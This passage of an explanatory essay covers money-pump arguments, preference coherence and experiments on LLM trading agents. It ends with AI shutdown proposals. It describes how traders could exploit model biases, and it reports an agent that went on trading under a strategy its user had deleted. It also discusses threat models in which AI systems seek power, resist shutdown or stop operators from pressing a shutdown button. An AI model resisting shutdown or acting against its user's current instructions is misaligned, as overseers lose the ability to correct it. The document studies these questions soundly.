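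With the same rational role, losses counted 1.12 to 1.90 times as much as gains, compared with about 2.25 times for people. Weak loss aversion makes a model more willing to trade, and could also make the eight-trade pump easier to run. In the square-root version of that pump, the trader needs only two other goods if losses count 1.12 times as much as gains, but six if they count 2.25 times as much. But the pump also requires diminishing sensitivity, and Tak and colleagues found almost none for gains in Alibaba's Qwen3 when it reasoned before answering.

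### Staying with a losing style

A trader can also stick with a trading style that is doing badly. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32 investors with each of four models, using the 2024 stock prices of five large American companies. Each investor followed either a technical style, based on past prices and trading volume, or a fundamental style, based on the companies' accounts. Every ten trading days, the model reviewed its results and could change style. The prompts for half of the investors described them as averse to losses.

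The researchers scored each investor by how far its returns had fallen in the periods after which it kept its style. Loss-averse investors scored higher than other investors in 76 to 84 percent of pairwise comparisons, depending on the model, with ties counted as half. So a prompt can make a model more inclined to keep its style after a bad period. The score also counts a fall from a large gain to a smaller one, so it doesn't isolate reactions to actual losses.

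To check their method, Li and colleagues also ran GPT-4o mini without personality descriptions and randomly split the investors into two groups. The groups scored about the same, which suggests that the method doesn't create a difference by itself. This comparison doesn't show how readily GPT-4o mini changes style without a personality description. The scores measure only whether investors stayed with a style, not whether they were better off for staying.

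### A record of agents trading in real markets

Most of these experiments involve no real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of agents that traded cryptocurrencies for users. In the first, one version of Qwen3 ran 3,505 accounts for 21 days, all trading real money. The second had about 500 to 600 agents over its history and mostly traded imaginary money at live market prices.

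The researchers also replayed situations from these markets to compare models. In one test, they removed the option to do nothing and gave each model the same situation three times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 changed which asset it chose, or whether it bet on a rise or a fall, in 35 percent of cases. Two Qwen 3.7 models did so in about 90 to 95 percent. These changes had no measurable cost because the models' choices were no better than chance.

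Unstable choices could still lose money in a series of trades. The replay scored each decision separately, but an agent in a live market pays a fee every time it swaps assets. The first group of agents paid 2.3 percent per swap, so switching to another asset and back would have cost about 4.5 percent even if prices hadn't moved. An agent that keeps its current holding unless another is clearly better would avoid much of this cost.

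Barton and colleagues have some evidence in favor of restraint. Among the prompts they compared, one that encouraged restraint in general terms scored 0.52 points higher, with a plausible range of 0.16 to 0.97, and led agents to intervene least often. Across the prompts, more frequent intervention went with lower scores. They call this result provisional because they have had to retract similar findings before. It can also be explained simply without money pumps, since agents that can't predict prices have little to gain from trading more.

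Committing to a plan had a larger effect. In the second group, 43 percent of positions rose by at least 3 percent at some point within a day, yet almost half of those ended in a loss. Failing to keep gains seems to have been a bigger problem for these agents than selling too early. Barton and colleagues calculate that automatically closing each position after a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain would have improved returns by an average of 0.39 percentage points per position. About 60 percent of the improvement came from preventing very large losses. Such a rule works much like resolute choice, except that the trading system carries out the plan and the agent cannot reconsider. None of the exit rules they tried was profitable overall, though.

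Agents can also keep following a plan after the reason for it is gone. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. The information agents were shown also affected their choices. They saw a list of the three assets that had risen most, and chose the third about 1.75 times as often as the unlisted fourth. A trader who could influence such a list might steer agents toward an offer without changing its terms.

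### Cycles, and the test that is missing

To pump a model as the dean pumps the professor, a trader would first need to find a cycle in its preferences. Buchanan and Foster tested for cycles by taking portfolios in sets of three and offering each set in pairs, describing each portfolio by its expected return and risk. On an index where 1 means no violations of transitivity, eleven of the twelve models scored at least 0.957, including four that scored 1.000. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.857.

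Even these few violations may not all be true cycles. For Claude and the other models whose internal scores are hidden, Buchanan and Foster estimated preferences mostly from repeated answers, which include some randomness. If three portfolios are almost equally attractive, chance alone can make the answers appear to form a cycle. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Tak and colleagues found that models that reason before answering satisfy the axioms of rational choice more often, so cycles may be even rarer when models are allowed to reason.

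A tendency to pick the first option could make a model exploitable even if its preferences contain no cycle. Suppose the model values an option *a* dollars more when it is listed first. If a trader always lists the offer first, the model accepts any swap that makes it worse off by less than *a*. Repeated swaps would produce the same gradual loss as accepting changes too small to notice. Trading only if the model accepts the swap in both orders would prevent this, because it would then accept only swaps that gain it more than *a*. It would also refuse some smaller gains. In practice *a* is probably small, since Buchanan and Foster found that the bias determined choices only between identical or nearly identical portfolios.

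*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) proposes a test of how a model responds to cycles in its own preferences. The model considers a game and says which card it would rather have from every pair in a set of six. The researchers look for cycles in the answers, then ask whether the model wants to change its preferences to remove each one. Gustafsson would count agreeing to remove a cycle as conceding the money-pump argument, while a model that kept its cycle would need some other defense.

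None of these studies carried out the trades, so whether reluctance to trade would protect a language model from a money pump appears to be untested. A direct test would start with a preference cycle that a model shows consistently, in both orders of the options and several wordings, and then offer the model each swap in turn for a small fee. Some copies of the model would be told to keep what they hold unless an offer is clearly better, and others would not. Including some genuine improvements among the offers would show what gains the instruction makes the model miss.

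Results from one model may not apply to another. Most of the experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, while Claude Fable 5 and Qwen 3.7 appear only in Barton and colleagues' trading record. Even versions of the same model can differ greatly. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, Llama 3.1 70B pushed prices far above what the shares were worth, while its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, kept them almost exactly at 14.

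## Whether an agent that cannot be pumped is coherent after all

Suppose someone ran that test on a language model, and no series of offers ever left the model with less than it could have kept. It would be tempting to call the model coherent, but the word could mean any of three things:

- **One-way ranking:** we can rank the agent's possible holdings so that no trade it accepts takes it to a lower rank.
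- **Predictive ranking:** one complete ranking predicts every answer. The agent accepts any offer that ranks above its holding and refuses all others.
- **Expected utility:** the agent's choices among lotteries follow the probability-weighted average of one scale of value.

Apart from how it handles ties, an expected-utility maximizer has a predictive ranking, and any agent with a predictive ranking has a one-way ranking. But an agent can have a one-way ranking without a predictive one, or a predictive ranking without being an expected-utility maximizer.

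### Sorting the holdings

Take an agent whose answer depends only on its current holding and the offer. Suppose it has finitely many possible holdings, and no series of accepted swaps brings it back to one it had before. We can then build a one-way ranking by sorting:

1. At least one holding must be such that the agent wouldn't swap it for any other. Otherwise it could go on swapping forever and would eventually return to an earlier holding.
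2. Put that holding at the top of the ranking and take it off the list.
3. The holdings still on the list contain no cycle either, so there is again one that the agent wouldn't swap for any of the rest. Put it next, and continue until the list is empty.

If the agent would swap x for y, then y must have left the list before x. So y ranks higher, and every accepted swap moves the agent up the ranking.

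*Why Subagents?* calls a holding's position in such an order its "weak utility". If the agent prefers one holding to another, the preferred one has the higher position, but a higher position doesn't imply a preference. With the essay's four pizzas, the one with both toppings comes first and plain cheese comes last, with pepperoni and mushroom in either order between them.

Some cycles are harmless, such as when an agent swaps a red pen for a blue one and back again at no cost. To allow for this, we can treat all the holdings in such a cycle as tied and rank the tied groups instead. An accepted swap may then leave the rank of the agent's holdings unchanged but never lowers it.

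An agent that always accepts a free dollar is safe from money pumps exactly when it has a one-way ranking that puts every holding above its sourings. If a trader could lead it from A to A−, anyone could then complete a cycle by giving the dollar back, and a one-way ranking rules out cycles.

Without the condition about sourings, an agent can very easily have a one-way ranking. An agent that pays a dollar for the contract it already holds and then refuses every other offer has one, with A− above A. An agent that refuses everything fits every possible ranking, which for ten holdings means more than 3.6 million strict orders, because it never makes a trade that could contradict one. Nobody could tell from its trades alone whether it likes money, dislikes it or has no preferences at all.

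### Three pizzas and six swaps

A ranking meant to predict trades must also predict refusals. John and David change their pizza only if both prefer the new one. Of the six possible swaps among mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, they accept only one, from mushroom to pepperoni. Here are the complete rankings that put pepperoni above mushroom, with the swaps that each wrongly predicts they will accept.

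| Ranking, lowest first | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni | Mushroom to anchovy, anchovy to pepperoni |
| Anchovy, mushroom, pepperoni | Anchovy to mushroom, anchovy to pepperoni |
| Mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy | Mushroom to anchovy, pepperoni to anchovy |
| Mushroom and anchovy tied, then pepperoni | Anchovy to pepperoni |
| Mushroom, then anchovy and pepperoni tied | Mushroom to anchovy |

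All five are one-way rankings, but none gets all six swaps right. A ranking that put pepperoni level with or below mushroom would miss the one swap they accept.

A numerical scale with a trading margin does better, predicting all six answers correctly if mushroom is worth 0, anchovy 1 and pepperoni 2, and the pair trade only for a gain of more than 1.5. So some agents that seem unable to compare options behave just like agents that ignore small differences.

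This doesn't work for every gap. Suppose an agent would accept a penny to go with its apple, and then another penny, but can't rank an orange against the apple alone, the apple with one penny or the apple with two. Each penny would have to be worth more than the margin, so the apple with two pennies would be worth more than the plain apple by over twice the margin. But the orange's value would have to be within one margin of both, which is impossible.

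### From swaps to lotteries

An agent can have a predictive ranking of lotteries, and be safe from money pumps, without maximizing expected utility. Consider an agent that ranks lotteries by their worst prize and swaps only for a higher one. It prefers a certain dollar to a chance p of winning $1 million, however close p is to 1. If we set the utility of nothing at zero, an expected-utility maximizer with this preference would need

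u($1) > p · u($1 million)

for every p below 1. This means that u($1) would have to be at least u($1 million), but the agent prefers a certain million to a certain dollar.

Nobody can pump this agent, though. Every swap it makes raises the least it can end up with. A souring of its original lottery would pay less than the original worst prize in at least one case, so no series of swaps can leave the agent with one. Its problem is that it misses gains, since it would give up a nearly certain million dollars for one dollar.

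Gustafsson rules out this agent with the further principle that making one prize in a lottery worse should make the whole lottery worse. The agent violates it by treating "$2 or nothing" and "$1 or nothing" as equally good. That may well be irrational, but we can't show this by pointing to a sure loss.

Other departures from expected utility do allow a pump. The person in the earlier die-roll example prefers a certain $1 million to a coin flip for $3 million, but reverses this preference when both come after the same risk of getting nothing. We adapt Gustafsson's pump for such reversals. The person holds a ticket that pays nothing if a die lands on one or two and otherwise gives them the coin flip. Before the roll, a trader offers to go away for a small fee. If the person declines and the die lands on three or more, the trader will offer $1 million for the coin flip.

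The person knows that they would accept the million, so declining to pay would leave them with a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They prefer keeping the ticket to that chance, even after paying the fee. They therefore pay to keep a ticket that they could have kept by refusing both offers.

### When the past is part of the outcome

The sorting proof doesn't apply to an agent that remembers which options it has turned down. Under Thornley's policy, an agent never takes anything worse than an option it has turned down. If it starts with an apple, it may swap the apple for an orange. If it starts with an orange on another day, it may swap the orange for an apple minus a penny. It also accepts a free penny. Together these swaps form a cycle from the apple to the orange, to the apple minus a penny, and back to the apple.

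So no one-way ranking puts the apple above the apple minus a penny. Yet nobody can pump this agent, because in any single series it remembers turning down the apple. We can find a one-way ranking for it only if we count what it remembers as part of its holding.

*Why Subagents?* makes this move with a traveler who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, DC, but prefers Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. No ranking of the two cities fits both preferences. If we split New York into "New York from DC" and "New York from Philadelphia", and do the same for Boston, the conflict disappears. The traveler can't go directly from one New York to the other, so they have no preference between them. Wentworth calls the missing information *hidden state*, meaning something inside a system that affects its choices but an observer may not see.

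If every outcome includes the entire past, no outcome recurs and cycles are impossible. The professor who ends up with contract A and $60 less has reached a new outcome, "A after three swaps with the dean". We could give utility 1 to whatever history an agent actually produces and utility 0 to every other. The agent would then maximize utility no matter what it did, but the same method would make any object a utility maximizer, even a falling stone.

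We have good reasons to include some history. A person who pays to move to the coast every June and back to the city every September completes a cycle, but nobody has pumped them if they value the year as a whole. We can test for a real cycle by fixing the date and offering them trades between tickets for next July. If they swapped the coast for the mountains and the mountains for the city, then paid to get the coast back, they would have lost money for nothing.

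Gustafsson's limit, which merges outcomes whenever rationality requires indifference between them, also applies to Maurice, who thought it cowardly to stay at home instead of mountaineering. Gustafsson argues that a person may care about being a coward, but not about which alternative was available. We should therefore describe staying at home when the alternative is Rome as "staying at home without being a coward". A preference between that outcome and mountaineering is then testable, because someone could conceivably have to choose between them.

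By the same reasoning, the traveler needs a reason to treat the two New Yorks differently. If a friend joins them in DC, the friend's company is such a reason, and we can include it in the descriptions of the outcomes. If their only reason is the route itself, Gustafsson would probably count the two New Yorks as one outcome, and the conflict would return.

His limit relies on a judgment about what people may rationally care about, so it can't settle the matter for someone who disagrees with that judgment. For prediction, a more practical test is whether the description helps us anticipate the next choice. Splitting New York does, because we can expect the traveler to choose New York again after their next trip from DC. If we instead give utility 1 to whatever happens, we can't use the description to predict a choice before it is made.

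### The theorems cited for coherence

Much of this debate concerns AI. Many writers on AI safety have argued that advanced AI systems will avoid *dominated strategies*, which leave an agent worse off than some alternative in a respect it cares about and better off in none. They cite "coherence theorems" to conclude that these systems will act as expected-utility maximizers, and often add that maximizers are likely to seek power and resist shutdown. Thornley argues that none of the theorems supports the conclusion that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility.

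| Theorem | Result | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker–Jeffrey | Agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms act as if maximizing expected utility | A link between breaking the axioms and losing something |
| Dutch book theorems | People whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | A restriction on preferences as well as beliefs |
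| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | A restriction on preferences, and a link to losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of positive probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro tried in 2007 to derive expected utility directly from a lack of vulnerabilities. Thornley objects that Omohundro overlooked completeness, and so assumed that preferences without cycles must form a complete ranking. John and David's pizza preferences are a counterexample. Thornley says Omohundro also overlooked continuity. The agent that ranks lotteries by their worst prize violates that condition.

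Thornley distinguishes theorems from money-pump arguments, which need assumptions that could be false. The label matters less than the assumptions, since we can turn any such argument into a theorem by listing them as conditions. Gustafsson's pump for incomplete preferences requires that a choice depend only on what the agent can still reach. An AI system that remembers the options it turned down doesn't meet this condition. Gustafsson may be right that such a system is irrational, but that wouldn't imply that nobody will build one.

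Completeness is especially important because, as Thornley points out, Gustafsson assumes it in his arguments for the other three axioms. But some of his pumps don't need it, including the one for the die-roll reversal and those for cycles that contain at least one strict preference. So even if Thornley is right about completeness, an agent with incomplete preferences still has reason to avoid that reversal and those cycles.

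### Could a simpler agent do as well?

Some critics reply that an agent with complete preferences can avoid the same losses more simply. A result cited in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports part of this reply by showing that preferences have a complete and transitive extension exactly when they are Suzumura consistent. If the agent with the apple settled on ranking the orange just above the apple, it would swap the apple for the orange and refuse to swap back for less, without having to remember anything.

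If training rewarded only results, and memory used scarce resources, training might therefore favor the agent with complete preferences. But the advantage would come from that agent's simplicity, since the agent with gaps in its preferences performs equally well when it knows which offers are coming. A developer who wanted the gaps could also reward them directly. We need empirical evidence, rather than a proof about trades, to learn which kind of agent tends to result from training.

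Wentworth and Lorell expect pressure from the agent itself, since it can gain by signing their randomized contract. Petersen replies that an agent following Dynamic Strong Maximality can't expect to gain from such a contract, because it already avoids every foreseeable sure loss and missed sure gain.

Wentworth answers that such an agent effectively completes its preferences at the start. Once it has picked a plan, it acts as though it had a complete ranking that favored that plan.

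### Do the gaps close over time?

Petersen responds by distinguishing what an agent may choose from what it does choose. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay. Similarly, an agent that may choose either A+ or B might choose B today and A+ tomorrow. Someone who inferred from today's choice that it preferred B would then predict tomorrow's choice wrongly.

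In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley uses a puzzle about someone who can't compare a scuba holiday with a safari to argue that agents can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. He also argues that the relationship between preferring an option and being rationally permitted to choose it is subtler than people usually assume.

If an agent knows every offer it might receive, or has probabilities for them, Petersen argues that its gaps don't close at all. It can start on any acceptable plan, and all of its later behavior belongs to that plan. For unexpected offers without chance events, he proves several results:

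- If the new offers contain only outcomes the agent already knew it could reach, its choice among the acceptable ones stays as arbitrary as before.
- If the offers bring new outcomes, some gaps may close in practice. Suppose the agent swaps its apple for an orange, thinking that trading is over, and someone then offers it the apple minus a penny. It can't rank this against the orange, but it has to refuse because it gave up the whole apple. It therefore acts as if it preferred the orange.
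- Some choices always remain arbitrary. If the outcomes fall into groups, with every pair comparable inside a group and no pair comparable across groups, then at least one outcome from each group stays open.

Suppose an AI system could shut down on any of three days with any of ten amounts of money, and compares only outcomes with the same shutdown day. There are 30 outcomes and 300 pairs with different days. The last result guarantees an arbitrary choice among at least three outcomes, the best one for each day, so it covers at least three of the 300 pairs. The system may also keep many other gaps, depending on which offers it has turned down.

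The result also requires comparability to be transitive, which it often isn't when an agent has ordinary preference gaps. Suppose adding a penny to the orange doesn't settle an agent's choice between the orange and the apple, but adding $5 does. The result doesn't cover this agent, because the apple is comparable to the orange plus $5, and the orange plus $5 is comparable to the orange, but the apple is not comparable to the orange.

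Petersen continues this work in *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, a forthcoming paper listed on PhilPeople. It starts from the economist Robert Aumann's view that completeness doesn't describe people accurately and isn't very compelling as a norm. This view may conflict with the demand for consistency over time, even in everyday decisions where preferences never change.

### Which defenses give which ranking

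The table applies the first two meanings of coherence to each defense, counting only rankings that put a holding above its sourings.

| Defense | One-way ranking? | Predictive ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing every offer | Yes | No, because it refuses free gains |
| Refusing anything worse than a past holding | Only if outcomes include past holdings | Only with the same addition |
| Looking ahead, with cyclic preferences | No, because the agent pays for what it already has | No |
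| Keeping the holding unless the offer is strictly preferred | Yes, if the preferences have no cycle | Only if every gap can count as a tie |
| Sticking to a plan | Only if outcomes include the plan | Only with the same addition |
| Refusing anything worse than an option turned down | Only if outcomes include those options | Only with the same addition |
| Using one scale behind a filter | Yes | Not in general |
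| Trading only above a safe margin | Yes, on the scale v plus money | No, because it refuses smaller gains |
| Signing a contract that fixes a complete ranking | Yes | Yes |

The filter fails to give a predictive ranking for the same reason the pizza committee does. The earlier tenant would accept only one swap among the three flats, her own for the third.

None of these defenses turns an agent into an expected-utility maximizer. Even with the contract, John and David have only a ranking of pizzas, and to maximize expected utility they would also have to meet conditions on how they rank lotteries. An expected-utility maximizer that adopted a margin or a filter would start to turn down gains and would no longer behave like a maximizer.

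### Predicting an AI system's behavior

If we know only that nobody can pump an AI system, we can predict that it won't pay a trader for something it could keep for free. To predict which offers it will accept, we also need to know what it prefers, what it remembers and which rule it follows. Even if it maximized expected utility, it might care only about playing legal moves in a game of chess. Bales concludes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that working out what goals, if any, a system is likely to develop can matter more than formally modeling its decision procedure.

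Thornley's shutdown proposal depends more directly on whether preferential gaps survive. The system would have preferences between outcomes with the same shutdown time, but a preferential gap between outcomes with different shutdown times. It would then have no reason to spend resources on pressing its shutdown button or stopping others from pressing it. Indifference between those outcomes wouldn't be enough, because a small extra reward for a later shutdown would give the system a reason to delay it.

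Wentworth worries that a system following Petersen's rule might pick a plan that settles whether the button ends up pressed, and then stop its operators from changing the result. Petersen replies that the proposal includes further requirements to prevent this. In his view, the gaps are there to ensure the system doesn't mind a change in the chances of different shutdown times. But he acknowledges that he hasn't yet formally described a system that follows both his rule and Thornley's other requirements.
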